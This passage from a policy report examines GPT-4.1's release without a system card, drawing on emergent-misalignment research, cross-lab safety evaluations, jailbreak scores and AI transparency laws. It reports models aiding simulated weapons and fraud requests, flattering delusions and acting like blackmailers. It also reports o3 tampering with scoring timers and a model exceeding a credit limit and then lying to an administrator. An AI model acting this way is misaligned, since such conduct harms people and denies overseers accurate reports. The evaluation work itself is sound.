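When the training data also included ordinary conversations, the models answered plain questions normally but still misbehaved when something in the request resembled the examples of insecure code. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o in every comparison. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained both models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Both then gave more misaligned answers to questions with a maritime theme than to the same questions without it. The misalignment spread more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o to questions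 that didn't mention the sea. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, with or without the note about a class.

This matters to businesses because they could fine-tune GPT-4.1 from the day it came out. A software firm that trains a model on its own old code may accidentally include some security holes in mostly sound code. That is much milder than the data in these experiments, so the firm should not expect rates like 31%. But harmful content isn't always necessary to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4.1 by training the model on eccentric opinions about art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A customer would be unlikely to check a dataset for such opinions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

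Tan and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They added an instruction to every training example telling the model that it was malicious, then removed the instruction when they used the model. The model apparently treated the bad examples as obedience to the instruction, and its general character changed much less. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 and found that misaligned answers could return under innocent instructions, including one to seek the truth. They also retrained a version of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 ordinary conversations. It gave no misaligned answers to plain questions but still gave some when asked for Python text, so a company that tested it only with plain questions would have thought it was safe.

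None of these studies established why GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o. Evans noted only that the stronger model seemed more misaligned. General damage from training is an unlikely cause, since Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss of general knowledge in either model. They suggest that harmful training weakens a model's ability to keep different characters apart, but their evidence covers four model families and is not specific to GPT-4.1.

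The lack of a system card did not hide any of these findings. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card in August 2024, six months before researchers described the effect, and that card had no test of fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI could have added one for GPT-4.1, because the February paper was two months old by the launch. Such a test would have been welcome, but earlier cards gave no reason to expect it. OpenAI did study the effect in its own research. It trained a model to give wrong information about car maintenance and found that the model then gave a misaligned answer to someone who needed money quickly.

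SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 in response to the missing report, and said so. AiNews presented the insecure-code project as a response too, but that project was under way well before GPT-4.1 was released and would very likely have included the model whatever OpenAI had published.

### Anthropic's tests of misuse

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included for comparison.

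In the main experiment, a version of Claude Opus 4 that complies with almost any request played the user. It started from 250 short scenarios, wrote its own system messages and invented files and tools for the tested model to use. Another copy of Claude then scored how far the tested model had cooperated with misuse, usually without information identifying that model. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute values are not meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. But clear differences between models generally reflected differences in behaviour noticeable to a reader of the conversations.

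Bowman and colleagues found GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o "often more permissive than we would expect" with clearly harmful requests when the system message encouraged cooperation. Across the exercise, models helped simulated users look for nuclear materials and stolen identities on the dark web, make drugs and bombs, plan terrorist attacks and develop spyware. Some requests took several attempts or a weak excuse, such as a claim to be doing research, but in most cases simply asking was enough. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 first gave general categories of attack on sporting events, then became far more specific when the simulated user pressed it.

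GPT-4.1 also helped with less violent schemes. In one conversation, a simulated partner in a wealth-management firm asked it to rearrange the savings of a cautious 68-year-old widow to earn the firm more in fees. It moved her into risky funds and wrote lines to calm her if she objected. It estimated that the firm's yearly fees would rise from about 0.97% of her savings to between 2.6% and 3.2%. Claude's summary gives the increase as more than 3 percentage points, but those figures give about 1.6 to 2.2. GPT-4.1 had projected 3 points only after adding other charges. The conversation is alarming either way, but the error shows that automated summaries need checking.

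o3 resisted misuse much better. Bowman and colleagues judged it about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4, and more so than Claude Opus 4, which showed many of the same failings as the GPT models but usually needed a more elaborate excuse. Part of o3's caution came from refusing too much. It had high scores for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a second experiment, an automated investigator examined each model 50 times, mostly with short questions, and there o3 did no better than the Claude models. That experiment also produced an answer in which GPT-4.1 explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon after the simulated user claimed to be working on a government security assessment.

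Both companies switched off some of their models' usual safety filters, so misuse that worked in the tests might fail in normal use. The tests used the API, so they do not show how the models behave in ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and used its own models to ask the questions and score the answers. But it rated o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better, so favouritism is not an obvious problem. The companies also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

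In Anthropic's tests, all the models flattered users to some degree, but Bowman and colleagues found that extreme cases, in which a model encouraged what looked like delusions, were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. When one simulated user described withdrawal from an antipsychotic drug and claimed that people like them could put out streetlights by walking underneath, GPT-4.1 praised the user's courage. In invented situations designed to tempt a model into blackmail or similar acts, GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models.

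A system card would have covered jailbreaks, as the GPT-4.5 card did. In the same exercise, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised forms. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o complied more often than the reasoning models, particularly when the tester presented a harmful request as a question about history. The automated grader often made mistakes, but OpenAI's staff checked many answers by hand and still found a clear gap.

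OpenAI added that this weakness of the two models had been "previously reported in system cards" and on its Safety Evaluations Hub. That was true of GPT-4o, which had scored far below o1 on a similar test in the GPT-4.5 card. GPT-4.1 had no card, so OpenAI could have reported its weakness only on the hub, which opened a month after the launch. A card in April would probably have shown GPT-4.1 well behind o1 and perhaps close to GPT-4o, which would have been consistent with OpenAI's later claim that the two were equally safe.

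Some of Anthropic's other findings would have been new even to someone who had read a full system card. For the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI tested whether the model would keep to an honest developer's instructions when a hostile user tried to override them. In many of Anthropic's conversations, the system message itself encouraged harm, as it might if a criminal built a product on the API. A card would probably not have covered flattery either, because OpenAI said it first published evaluations of flattery with GPT-5, in August 2025. On blackmail and similar schemes, the nearest equivalent was Apollo Research's work on scheming in the GPT-4.5 card, but it is unknown whether Apollo would have tested GPT-4.1.

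### What outsiders could not replace

Outsiders can measure how a public model behaves, sometimes better than its developer can. They can test situations the company overlooked, and they have less reason to play down a bad result. A bank would have learned more about its own chatbot from a few hours of attacking it than from even a perfect system card.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are much harder from outside, because a refusal hides what a model can do. GPT-4.5, for instance, answered many of OpenAI's biology questions without its safeguards and none with them. Someone with access only to the public version would have learned almost nothing about how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Outsiders can partly get around this by fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests, as the insecure-code researchers did for one of their comparisons. But they still need experts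 who can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Claude could flag GPT-4.1's answer about anthrax as harmful, but that is not evidence that the answer would have helped a novice more than a library would.

Governments have also tested models with a developer's cooperation. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes tested o1 for a limited period with engineers, scientists and subject specialists, and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release. No similar government test of GPT-4.1 is known.

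Another weakness of the outside tests is that they came late. A system card at launch would have reached developers before they switched models, but SplxAI's results came eight days after launch and Anthropic's more than four months after. Anthropic also needed OpenAI to relax its filters, which OpenAI could have refused to do.

Outside tests also didn't cover the whole release. SplxAI and Anthropic tested only the full GPT-4.1, although OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 mini to every ChatGPT user. Tan and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini, but their result is weak evidence of how the model behaves without fine-tuning. Each group also used its own measures, so a developer couldn't compare SplxAI's failure rates with the scores in the GPT-4.5 card. OpenAI could have run the tests in that card on GPT-4.1 and published the results for both models in one table. Customers also couldn't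 learn from outside tests which tests OpenAI had run before 14 April, what it had found, or who had decided that the results were good enough.

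## What OpenAI published in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, a month after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT and opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of its models' safety test scores, including GPT-4.1's. The scores mostly support the company's claim that GPT-4.1 was about as safe as GPT-4o. The main exception is the harder of two jailbreak tests, on which no model on the page scored lower than GPT-4.1. The Hub left out several subjects that a system card would have covered.

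### The ChatGPT release

Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could now choose GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI expected to give Enterprise and Education customers access within weeks. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone, including free users. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025), OpenAI said users had asked for the models. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, still described GPT-4.1 as a model built for developers.

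According to eWeek, ChatGPT accepted up to 8,000 tokens from people on the free plan, 32,000 from Plus subscribers and 128,000 from Pro subscribers, while the API accepted a million. The lack of a safety test on very long inputs was therefore less of a problem in ChatGPT. But the new users were less able than developers to choose a model and test it before switching. Free users got GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI had removed the model it replaced.

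OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, compared GPT-4.1 with o3 that day. He also said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1's capabilities and safety before the API launch, and that the model had performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on standard safety evaluations.

If the first claim is right, OpenAI already had safety results when its spokesperson ruled out a system card in April. Heidecke did not say which tests the company had run or whether they covered severe risks. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) partly supports him, because the company wrote there that it used the listed tests internally when deciding on deployment. The company did not say whether the scores it posted in May were the ones its staff had seen in April.

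### Checking the parity claim

The Hub had four groups of tests. The first checked whether a model refused disallowed requests and still answered harmless ones, and the second checked how well it resisted jailbreaks. The third counted factual errors, using questions about people (PersonQA) and roughly 4,000 short questions on many subjects (SimpleQA). The fourth gave a model conflicting instructions and checked whether it followed those with the highest priority. OpenAI ranked its own system messages first, then the developer's messages, then the user's.

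The table below compares the Hub scores eWeek reported for GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o's scores in the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025. The last column gives the range for all models on the Hub, as reported in eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'* (2025). Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4.1, May 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2025 | All models on the Hub |
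|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, standard set | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 for most |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90–1.00 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.23–0.85 |
| PersonQA, correct answers | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.70 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 0.40 | No score in the card | 0.09–0.59 |
| System message against user | No score in eWeek | 0.68 | 0.50–0.85 |

Heidecke was right about disallowed content, but the standard test barely distinguishes between models. A rounded score of 0.99 can mean a failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, so one model could fail almost three times as often as another and have the same score. OpenAI acknowledged on the Hub that older tests stop showing meaningful differences as models improve, a problem it called saturation. Later that year, OpenAI said in its card for ChatGPT agent that it planned to stop publishing the standard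 set and use a harder one. The Hub also included "challenge" prompts, on which GPT-4o had scored 0.83 in February. Those would be a better check of parity, but eWeek did not report GPT-4.1's score on them.

GPT-4.1 scored only one point below GPT-4o on jailbreaks written by people, but 14 points below it on StrongReject. The first test measures the share of safe answers across a fixed set of prompts. The StrongReject score covers only the most effective techniques, so it is close to a worst case. It is more relevant to a business that expects determined attackers, because they can try many techniques and keep whichever works.

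Some of the 14-point gap could come from comparing figures from two documents. o3 followed the developer over the user in 86% of conflicts according to its April system card, yet eWeek reported that no model on the Hub scored above 77%. If both figures are right, o3's score fell by at least nine points in a month, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the test or the model. On StrongReject, GPT-4.1 can at best have tied with GPT-4o, because no model on the Hub scored below 0.23. eWeek noted that even GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4.1.

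(The o3 card lists much higher StrongReject scores, around 0.97, because OpenAI reported the overall share of safe answers there. By that measure o1 scored 0.97, compared with 0.87 on the stricter one.)

GPT-4.1 answered 63% of questions about people correctly, more than twice GPT-4o's share. eWeek did not report how often GPT-4.1 invented answers, but because 63% were correct, the rate was at most 37%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

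The results for conflicting instructions are the hardest to judge, because GPT-4o's February score of 0.68 is near the middle of the Hub's range and GPT-4.1 could have been well above or below it. Developers would have cared most about conflicts between their own messages and a user's. Scores on those conflicts ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, so at least one OpenAI model usually followed the user's message over the developer's.

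Heidecke's claim is therefore fair if "standard safety evaluations" meant refusal tests. But it is too simple as a description of all the results on the Hub, because GPT-4.1 did clearly better than GPT-4o on questions about people and apparently worse against the strongest jailbreaks.

### The smaller models

Free users needed to know how GPT-4.1 mini compared with GPT-4o mini, the model it replaced, more than whether it matched GPT-4o. The Hub included GPT-4.1 mini, but eWeek reported no separate scores for it. The overall ranges suggest it scored about 0.99 for refusing disallowed content and at least 0.90 against jailbreaks written by people. Its StrongReject score could have been anywhere from 0.23 to 0.85, a range too wide to show whether the change made free users safer.

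OpenAI does not appear to have posted any scores for GPT-4.1 nano, which it offered only in the API. Developers would mostly have used it for routine jobs, but a business that used it to answer customers still had no safety results for it after May. OpenAI documented the model's successor better. The GPT-5 system card names gpt-5-thinking-nano as the replacement and includes an appendix with test results for models that were not the card's main subject.

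### What the Hub left out

OpenAI called the Hub's scores a "subset" of its safety tests and a "snapshot", and advised people to read them alongside its system cards, Preparedness Framework assessments and the research it released with individual models. That advice was hard to follow for GPT-4.1, which had no system card and no published Preparedness assessment.

The table below compares what OpenAI published about GPT-4.1 with the contents that White House commitment 6 lists and with the system card for o3 and o4-mini. (The commitment probably did not apply to GPT-4.1, but it is a useful checklist.)

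| Content | In commitment 6? | In the o3 and o4-mini card? | When OpenAI published it for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Yes | Yes | 14 April, in the launch post |
| Refusal of disallowed text requests | Yes | Yes | 14 May, on the Hub |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | 14 May, on the Hub |
| Invented facts | Yes, as a limitation | Yes | 14 May, on the Hub |
| Conflicting instructions | Not by name | Yes | 14 May, on the Hub |
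| Bias and fairness | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Refusal of harmful requests with images | Not by name | Yes | Never |
| Severe-risk results | Yes, where disclosure is responsible | Yes | Never |
| Outside red-teaming | Not by name | Yes | Never |
| Description of training | No | Yes, in general terms | Never, apart from remarks in the launch post |
| Risk judgement by the Safety Advisory Group | No | Yes | Never |

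The Hub supplied much of the ordinary safety testing that critics had asked for. It also let businesses compare several models on one page, which is harder to do with separate system cards written months apart. OpenAI promised to keep the page current by adding results with "major model updates", according to *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, a TechCrunch article. A system card, by contrast, records what a company knew at launch and may soon be out of date.

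The Hub covered only text, which is odd because GPT-4.1 could also read images. For the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI had outside red-teamers enter images and compare answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini without knowing which model wrote each one. The red-teamers generally found the reasoning models safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI did not include GPT-4.1 in the comparison, although it released that model the same week as o3 and o4-mini.

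Cards also describe behaviour that standard scores miss. METR had access to early versions of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days, and caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. When the task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer to record an impossibly short time. Apollo Research gave a model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised it to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. A developer choosing a model for unsupervised work would want to know about such incidents, but none of the Hub's four groups of tests was designed to find them.

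OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for doing less outside testing of GPT-4.1. Its assessors examined o3 mainly for frontier risks, and the American and British government institutes focused on subjects such as hacking and biology, where GPT-4.1 was probably less capable. But the excuse doesn't apply to bias or images, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not publish a sentence on who had reviewed the model's risks and what they had concluded.

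### Parity and the outside results

Most of the weaknesses that outsiders found in GPT-4.1 are compatible with Heidecke's claim, because parity with GPT-4o was not a very high standard. In Anthropic's tests that summer, both models were too willing to help with harmful requests, so GPT-4.1 could have been as safe as GPT-4o and still had a serious problem.

Anthropic's conditions were also much harder than those of a standard refusal test, which OpenAI describes as checking whether a model complies with a disallowed request. In Anthropic's conversations, the system message often encouraged the harm, and the simulated user could press the model over many turns. Bowman and colleagues observed that once a model had started to act on a harmful request, it generally continued. A model could refuse nearly every request in the standard set and still comply under that kind of pressure.

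Many of the mistakes SplxAI found when it tested GPT-4.1 as a finance chatbot were answers to harmless questions unrelated to finance. Such answers would count as safe on the Hub. Models also score higher on the Hub's test for excessive refusals when they comply with harmless requests, so the same habit could lower a model's score with SplxAI and raise it with OpenAI. The tests of conflicting instructions were closer to what SplxAI measured, and GPT-4.1's scores on those would have been a more useful check than its score for refusals.

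OpenAI's claim was about the released model, not the copies that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code and tested. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave about as many well-aligned answers as GPT-4o.

How OpenAI collects hostile prompts may also have made GPT-4.1 look a little better than it was. In its August 2025 report on the exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI explained that human red-teamers had found the prompts in its test of system–user conflicts by attacking particular models. OpenAI then ran the prompts on other models, which may have had different weaknesses. The effect can be large. According to the GPT-4.5 card, o3-mini gave safe answers only 26% of the time on a set of jailbreaks that red-teamers had developed against it, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. On another set, made for deep research, o3-mini did better than GPT-4o, 61% to 40%. If red-teamers found some of the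 Hub's prompts by attacking GPT-4o, newer models such as GPT-4.1 had an advantage over it.

### Did criticism prompt the disclosure?

The reason for the disclosure is unclear. TechCrunch reported that AI researchers had accused OpenAI in April of lowering its transparency standards. Four weeks later, the company opened the Hub on the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT. CNBC reporter Hayden Field noted that the page appeared hours after she published an article about safety at AI companies.

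OpenAI described the Hub as part of a "company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety" and did not mention the missing system card. The Hub covered many models besides GPT-4.1, which fits that explanation but doesn't rule out that critics influenced OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* called the effort "much needed" and noted that a recent Gemini model had done worse than earlier ones on safety tests and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* was less enthusiastic and mentioned the lawsuits accusing OpenAI of using copyrighted material illegally.

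OpenAI did not concede that GPT-4.1 should have had a system card. Heidecke defended the April decision to release the model without one on the day the Hub opened.

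## Who decides on documentation now

As of late 2026, OpenAI could probably still legally release a model like GPT-4.1 in the United States without a public safety report. It is unlikely to do so, because it now publishes short reports even for modest updates. California has required public reports on frontier models since January 2026, but it defines those models by the computing power used to train them, and GPT-4.1 was probably below the threshold. The European threshold is lower, but much of the required information goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

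### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual computer calculations), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

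This definition avoids two of the problems with the White House commitments. A company can't avoid reporting by staying slightly behind the leader, because the model's rank doesn't matter. The threshold also stays fixed until lawmakers change it, so more models will cross it as training budgets grow.

Under SB 53, the total computing power used to train a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. OpenAI apparently made the full GPT-4.1 by continuing the training of an existing model, so it would have to include the computing power spent on that older model.

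The definition doesn't mention distillation. If OpenAI trained the GPT-4.1 models partly on GPT-4.5's answers, as Nathan Lambert guessed, it is not obvious that any of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 would count towards their totals. A developer could therefore pass on some of a very large model's abilities to a small one that stays below the threshold.

### Would GPT-4.1 have crossed the threshold?

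GPT-4.1 probably fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, although OpenAI has never disclosed the figure. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-4.1 would have needed roughly five times as much to reach the threshold. Interconnects estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much as GPT-4, which would put it above the threshold at around 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.1 was far cheaper to use than GPT-4.5 and was probably much smaller.

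A common rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Under this rule, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta and DeepSeek each reported using about 15 trillion tokens for large models in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-4.1's size, but as an illustration, training a model with 200 billion active parameters on that much data would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of California's threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 83 trillion tokens. GPT-4.1 would therefore have to be very large or have an unusual amount of training to qualify. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano were even less likely to qualify.

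If these estimates are roughly right, SB 53 would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-4.1, which matches what OpenAI chose to do in spring 2025.

The estimates also show a weakness in the law. Only the developer knows the total, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish that figure or to announce that a new model falls below the threshold. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated this. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition, and it must consider whether outsiders can check which models qualify. The legislature also noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation.

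### What a Californian report must contain

The developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Offering the model through an API counts as deployment. If GPT-4.1 had qualified, the scores that OpenAI posted in May would have come a month too late. It is less clear whether the trial on OpenRouter under code names would have counted as deployment, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

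Every frontier developer must include in the report its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their published safety framework. They can put all this in a system card. Developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the removals where possible and keep the full version for five years.

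SB 53 doesn't require most of what GPT-4.1's customers wanted to know, such as results on jailbreaks, bias, invented facts or conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with weapons, commits serious crimes without supervision or escapes control. The failures of SplxAI's finance chatbot, which answered trivia questions and wrote code for strangers, fall far below that threshold. OpenAI could have complied with the law by publishing a page or two on GPT-4.1, without telling a bank whether customers could get its chatbot to ignore its instructions.

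For the same reason, SB 53 at most partly replaces the White House commitments, which were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The developer also keeps some control over the contents, because the risk summaries cover only assessments done under its own framework. If that framework calls for little testing of a weaker model, the report will have little to summarise. However, a large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its framework, fails to publish a required report, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California law also now defines "frontier model", so a spokesperson there who says a model is not one is using a legal term.

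The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, so a customer who thinks a report is missing cannot sue under this part of the law. A fine of that size is trivial for OpenAI, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

Employees may matter more than customers here. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law and tell the attorney general or a superior. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to complain internally and send them monthly updates on the investigation. Safety staff are among the few people who could know both how much computing power was used to train a model and why it had no report.

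### OpenAI and state legislation

OpenAI had opposed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. An early version would have made developers of especially advanced systems assess risks under the supervision of a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, but legislators removed that body before the bill passed. A California Assembly committee analysis of the early version lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents.

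By July 2026, OpenAI supported state laws on the subject. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on the essentials. He wrote that democratic governments, "not solely" AI laboratories, should make the critical decisions, "starting with frontier safety".

That isn't necessarily a reversal. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. A company can reasonably accept a duty to publish while resisting a stricter one. OpenAI also had a practical reason to like matching laws, which spare it from following fifty different rules. Lehane warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should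 leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. But his essay is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position in April 2025, when the company alone decided that GPT-4.1 needed no report.

In Lehane's account, California set the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent checks of important disclosures. He thought the states' rules should have common elements, including a documented safety framework, public disclosure of risk assessments and their results, and reports of serious incidents.

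New York's law, the RAISE Act, differed more from California's when it was still a bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared the two at that stage and noted that the New York bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If New York now applies the rules that Lehane described, OpenAI will have to publish its risk assessments and results for covered models there too. That would add little for a model like GPT-4.1, unless New York covers smaller models than California does. In any case, OpenAI plans to remove the original GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027, two weeks after the act takes effect.

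In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress were drafting national rules that could change these arrangements, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train the original GPT-4. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed it, and GPT-4.1 may well have too.

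Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a public report. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice. Under the code, a developer sends a detailed model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for companies that follow the code, also treats model reports and public documentation separately.

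The code also relaxes the rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed, and doesn't require a public summary for them. Johannes Heidecke defended GPT-4.1 as weaker than o3 and about as safe as GPT-4o, which would fit this exception quite well. Under the code, the public in Europe might therefore have received no more documentation than it did in April 2025, but a regulator could have asked to see the evidence.

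Business customers would have gained more. Under the act, the provider of any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, must give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. Both duties apply whether or not the model is at the frontier. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 for companies that build on its models, but it never published a training summary and made only a few remarks about the training content at launch.

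These rules may never have a practical effect on GPT-4.1. The act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and OpenAI plans to withdraw all three GPT-4.1 models from the API before then.

| Rule | Would it cover a new model like GPT-4.1? | What the public would receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because of the 10^26 threshold | A report at release, if the model were covered |
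| EU rules on systemic risk | Possibly, because of the 10^25 threshold | At most a summary of the model report |
| EU rules for all general-purpose models | Yes | A summary of the training content |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, if it follows California's threshold | Risk assessments and results, if the model were covered |

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a new policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. It covers frontier models as California defines them and models with systemic risk under the EU act. OpenAI promises to record the results of its risk assessments for these models in a model report and to publish details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches".

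This promise doesn't cover a model outside both legal definitions. Such a model would still come under the older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But a release like GPT-4.1 would again be subject to the "plausible chance" test, and would probably fall outside the framework's testing and publication rules as well.

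In its new framework, OpenAI defines severe harm by California's figures, which are far lower than those in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, but the abilities OpenAI looks for have hardly changed. For both cyber offence and biological and chemical threats, the second of the new framework's three tiers closely matches the High threshold in version 2. GPT-4.1 would very probably have been in the lowest tier for both, so even a compulsory report on it could have been brief.

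The new framework also partly restores persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in version 2, by including "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its work on this category exploratory. It still prefers watching for misuse after release to testing models beforehand, so the change might not have produced any results for GPT-4.1.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for following California's rules, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the EU's. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for the EU, and the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about whether a model's risks are acceptable. The framework doesn't name the person or committee who decides whether a model is covered. Whether GPT-4.1 was covered was the disputed question, and OpenAI's staff and lawyers still seem to decide such questions internally unless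 a regulator takes them up.

Updates to existing models raise a similar problem. SB 53 requires a new report when a company deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The company decides what counts as substantially modified, and its framework must describe how it decides. OpenAI's framework has no explicit test. In the closest passage, OpenAI writes that it "may" conduct lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have changed. California's attorney general could reasonably ask whether that is specific enough.

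OpenAI will consider updating the European model reports for its most capable models every six months. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. GPT-4.1 seems to fit the second exception because it came out two days before the stronger o3, but the exception covers only updates to an existing report and would not excuse the lack of a first one.

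SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their legally required frameworks within 30 days. If a company cut a promise from that framework today, as OpenAI cut its promise to test specially fine-tuned models from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it would have to explain why. But OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is a new, separate document, so the rule may not cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

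### What OpenAI publishes for smaller updates

OpenAI's documentation practice has changed more than its obligations. It now keeps its safety documents on the Deployment Safety Hub, a website separate from the page of test scores it opened in May 2025. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, half of them addenda or updates about versions of existing models. GPT-6 Luna was the subject of two in October. The list also included a card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images, which is a specialised tool and not a frontier model.

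OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how little such a document needs to contain. OpenAI published it on 12 November 2025 for two models it described as the next iteration of GPT-5. The addendum refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards and gives new scores for disallowed content, jailbreaks and harmful requests that included images. The disallowed content scores come from a harder set of prompts, based on real conversations in which OpenAI's earlier models had done badly.

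OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language, sexual content, and self-harm requests that included an image. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of its predecessor on every disallowed-content measure, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual and violent content, mental health, and emotional reliance (a user's unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT). For the mental health topics, OpenAI added early figures from trials with live users, but warned that most were too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

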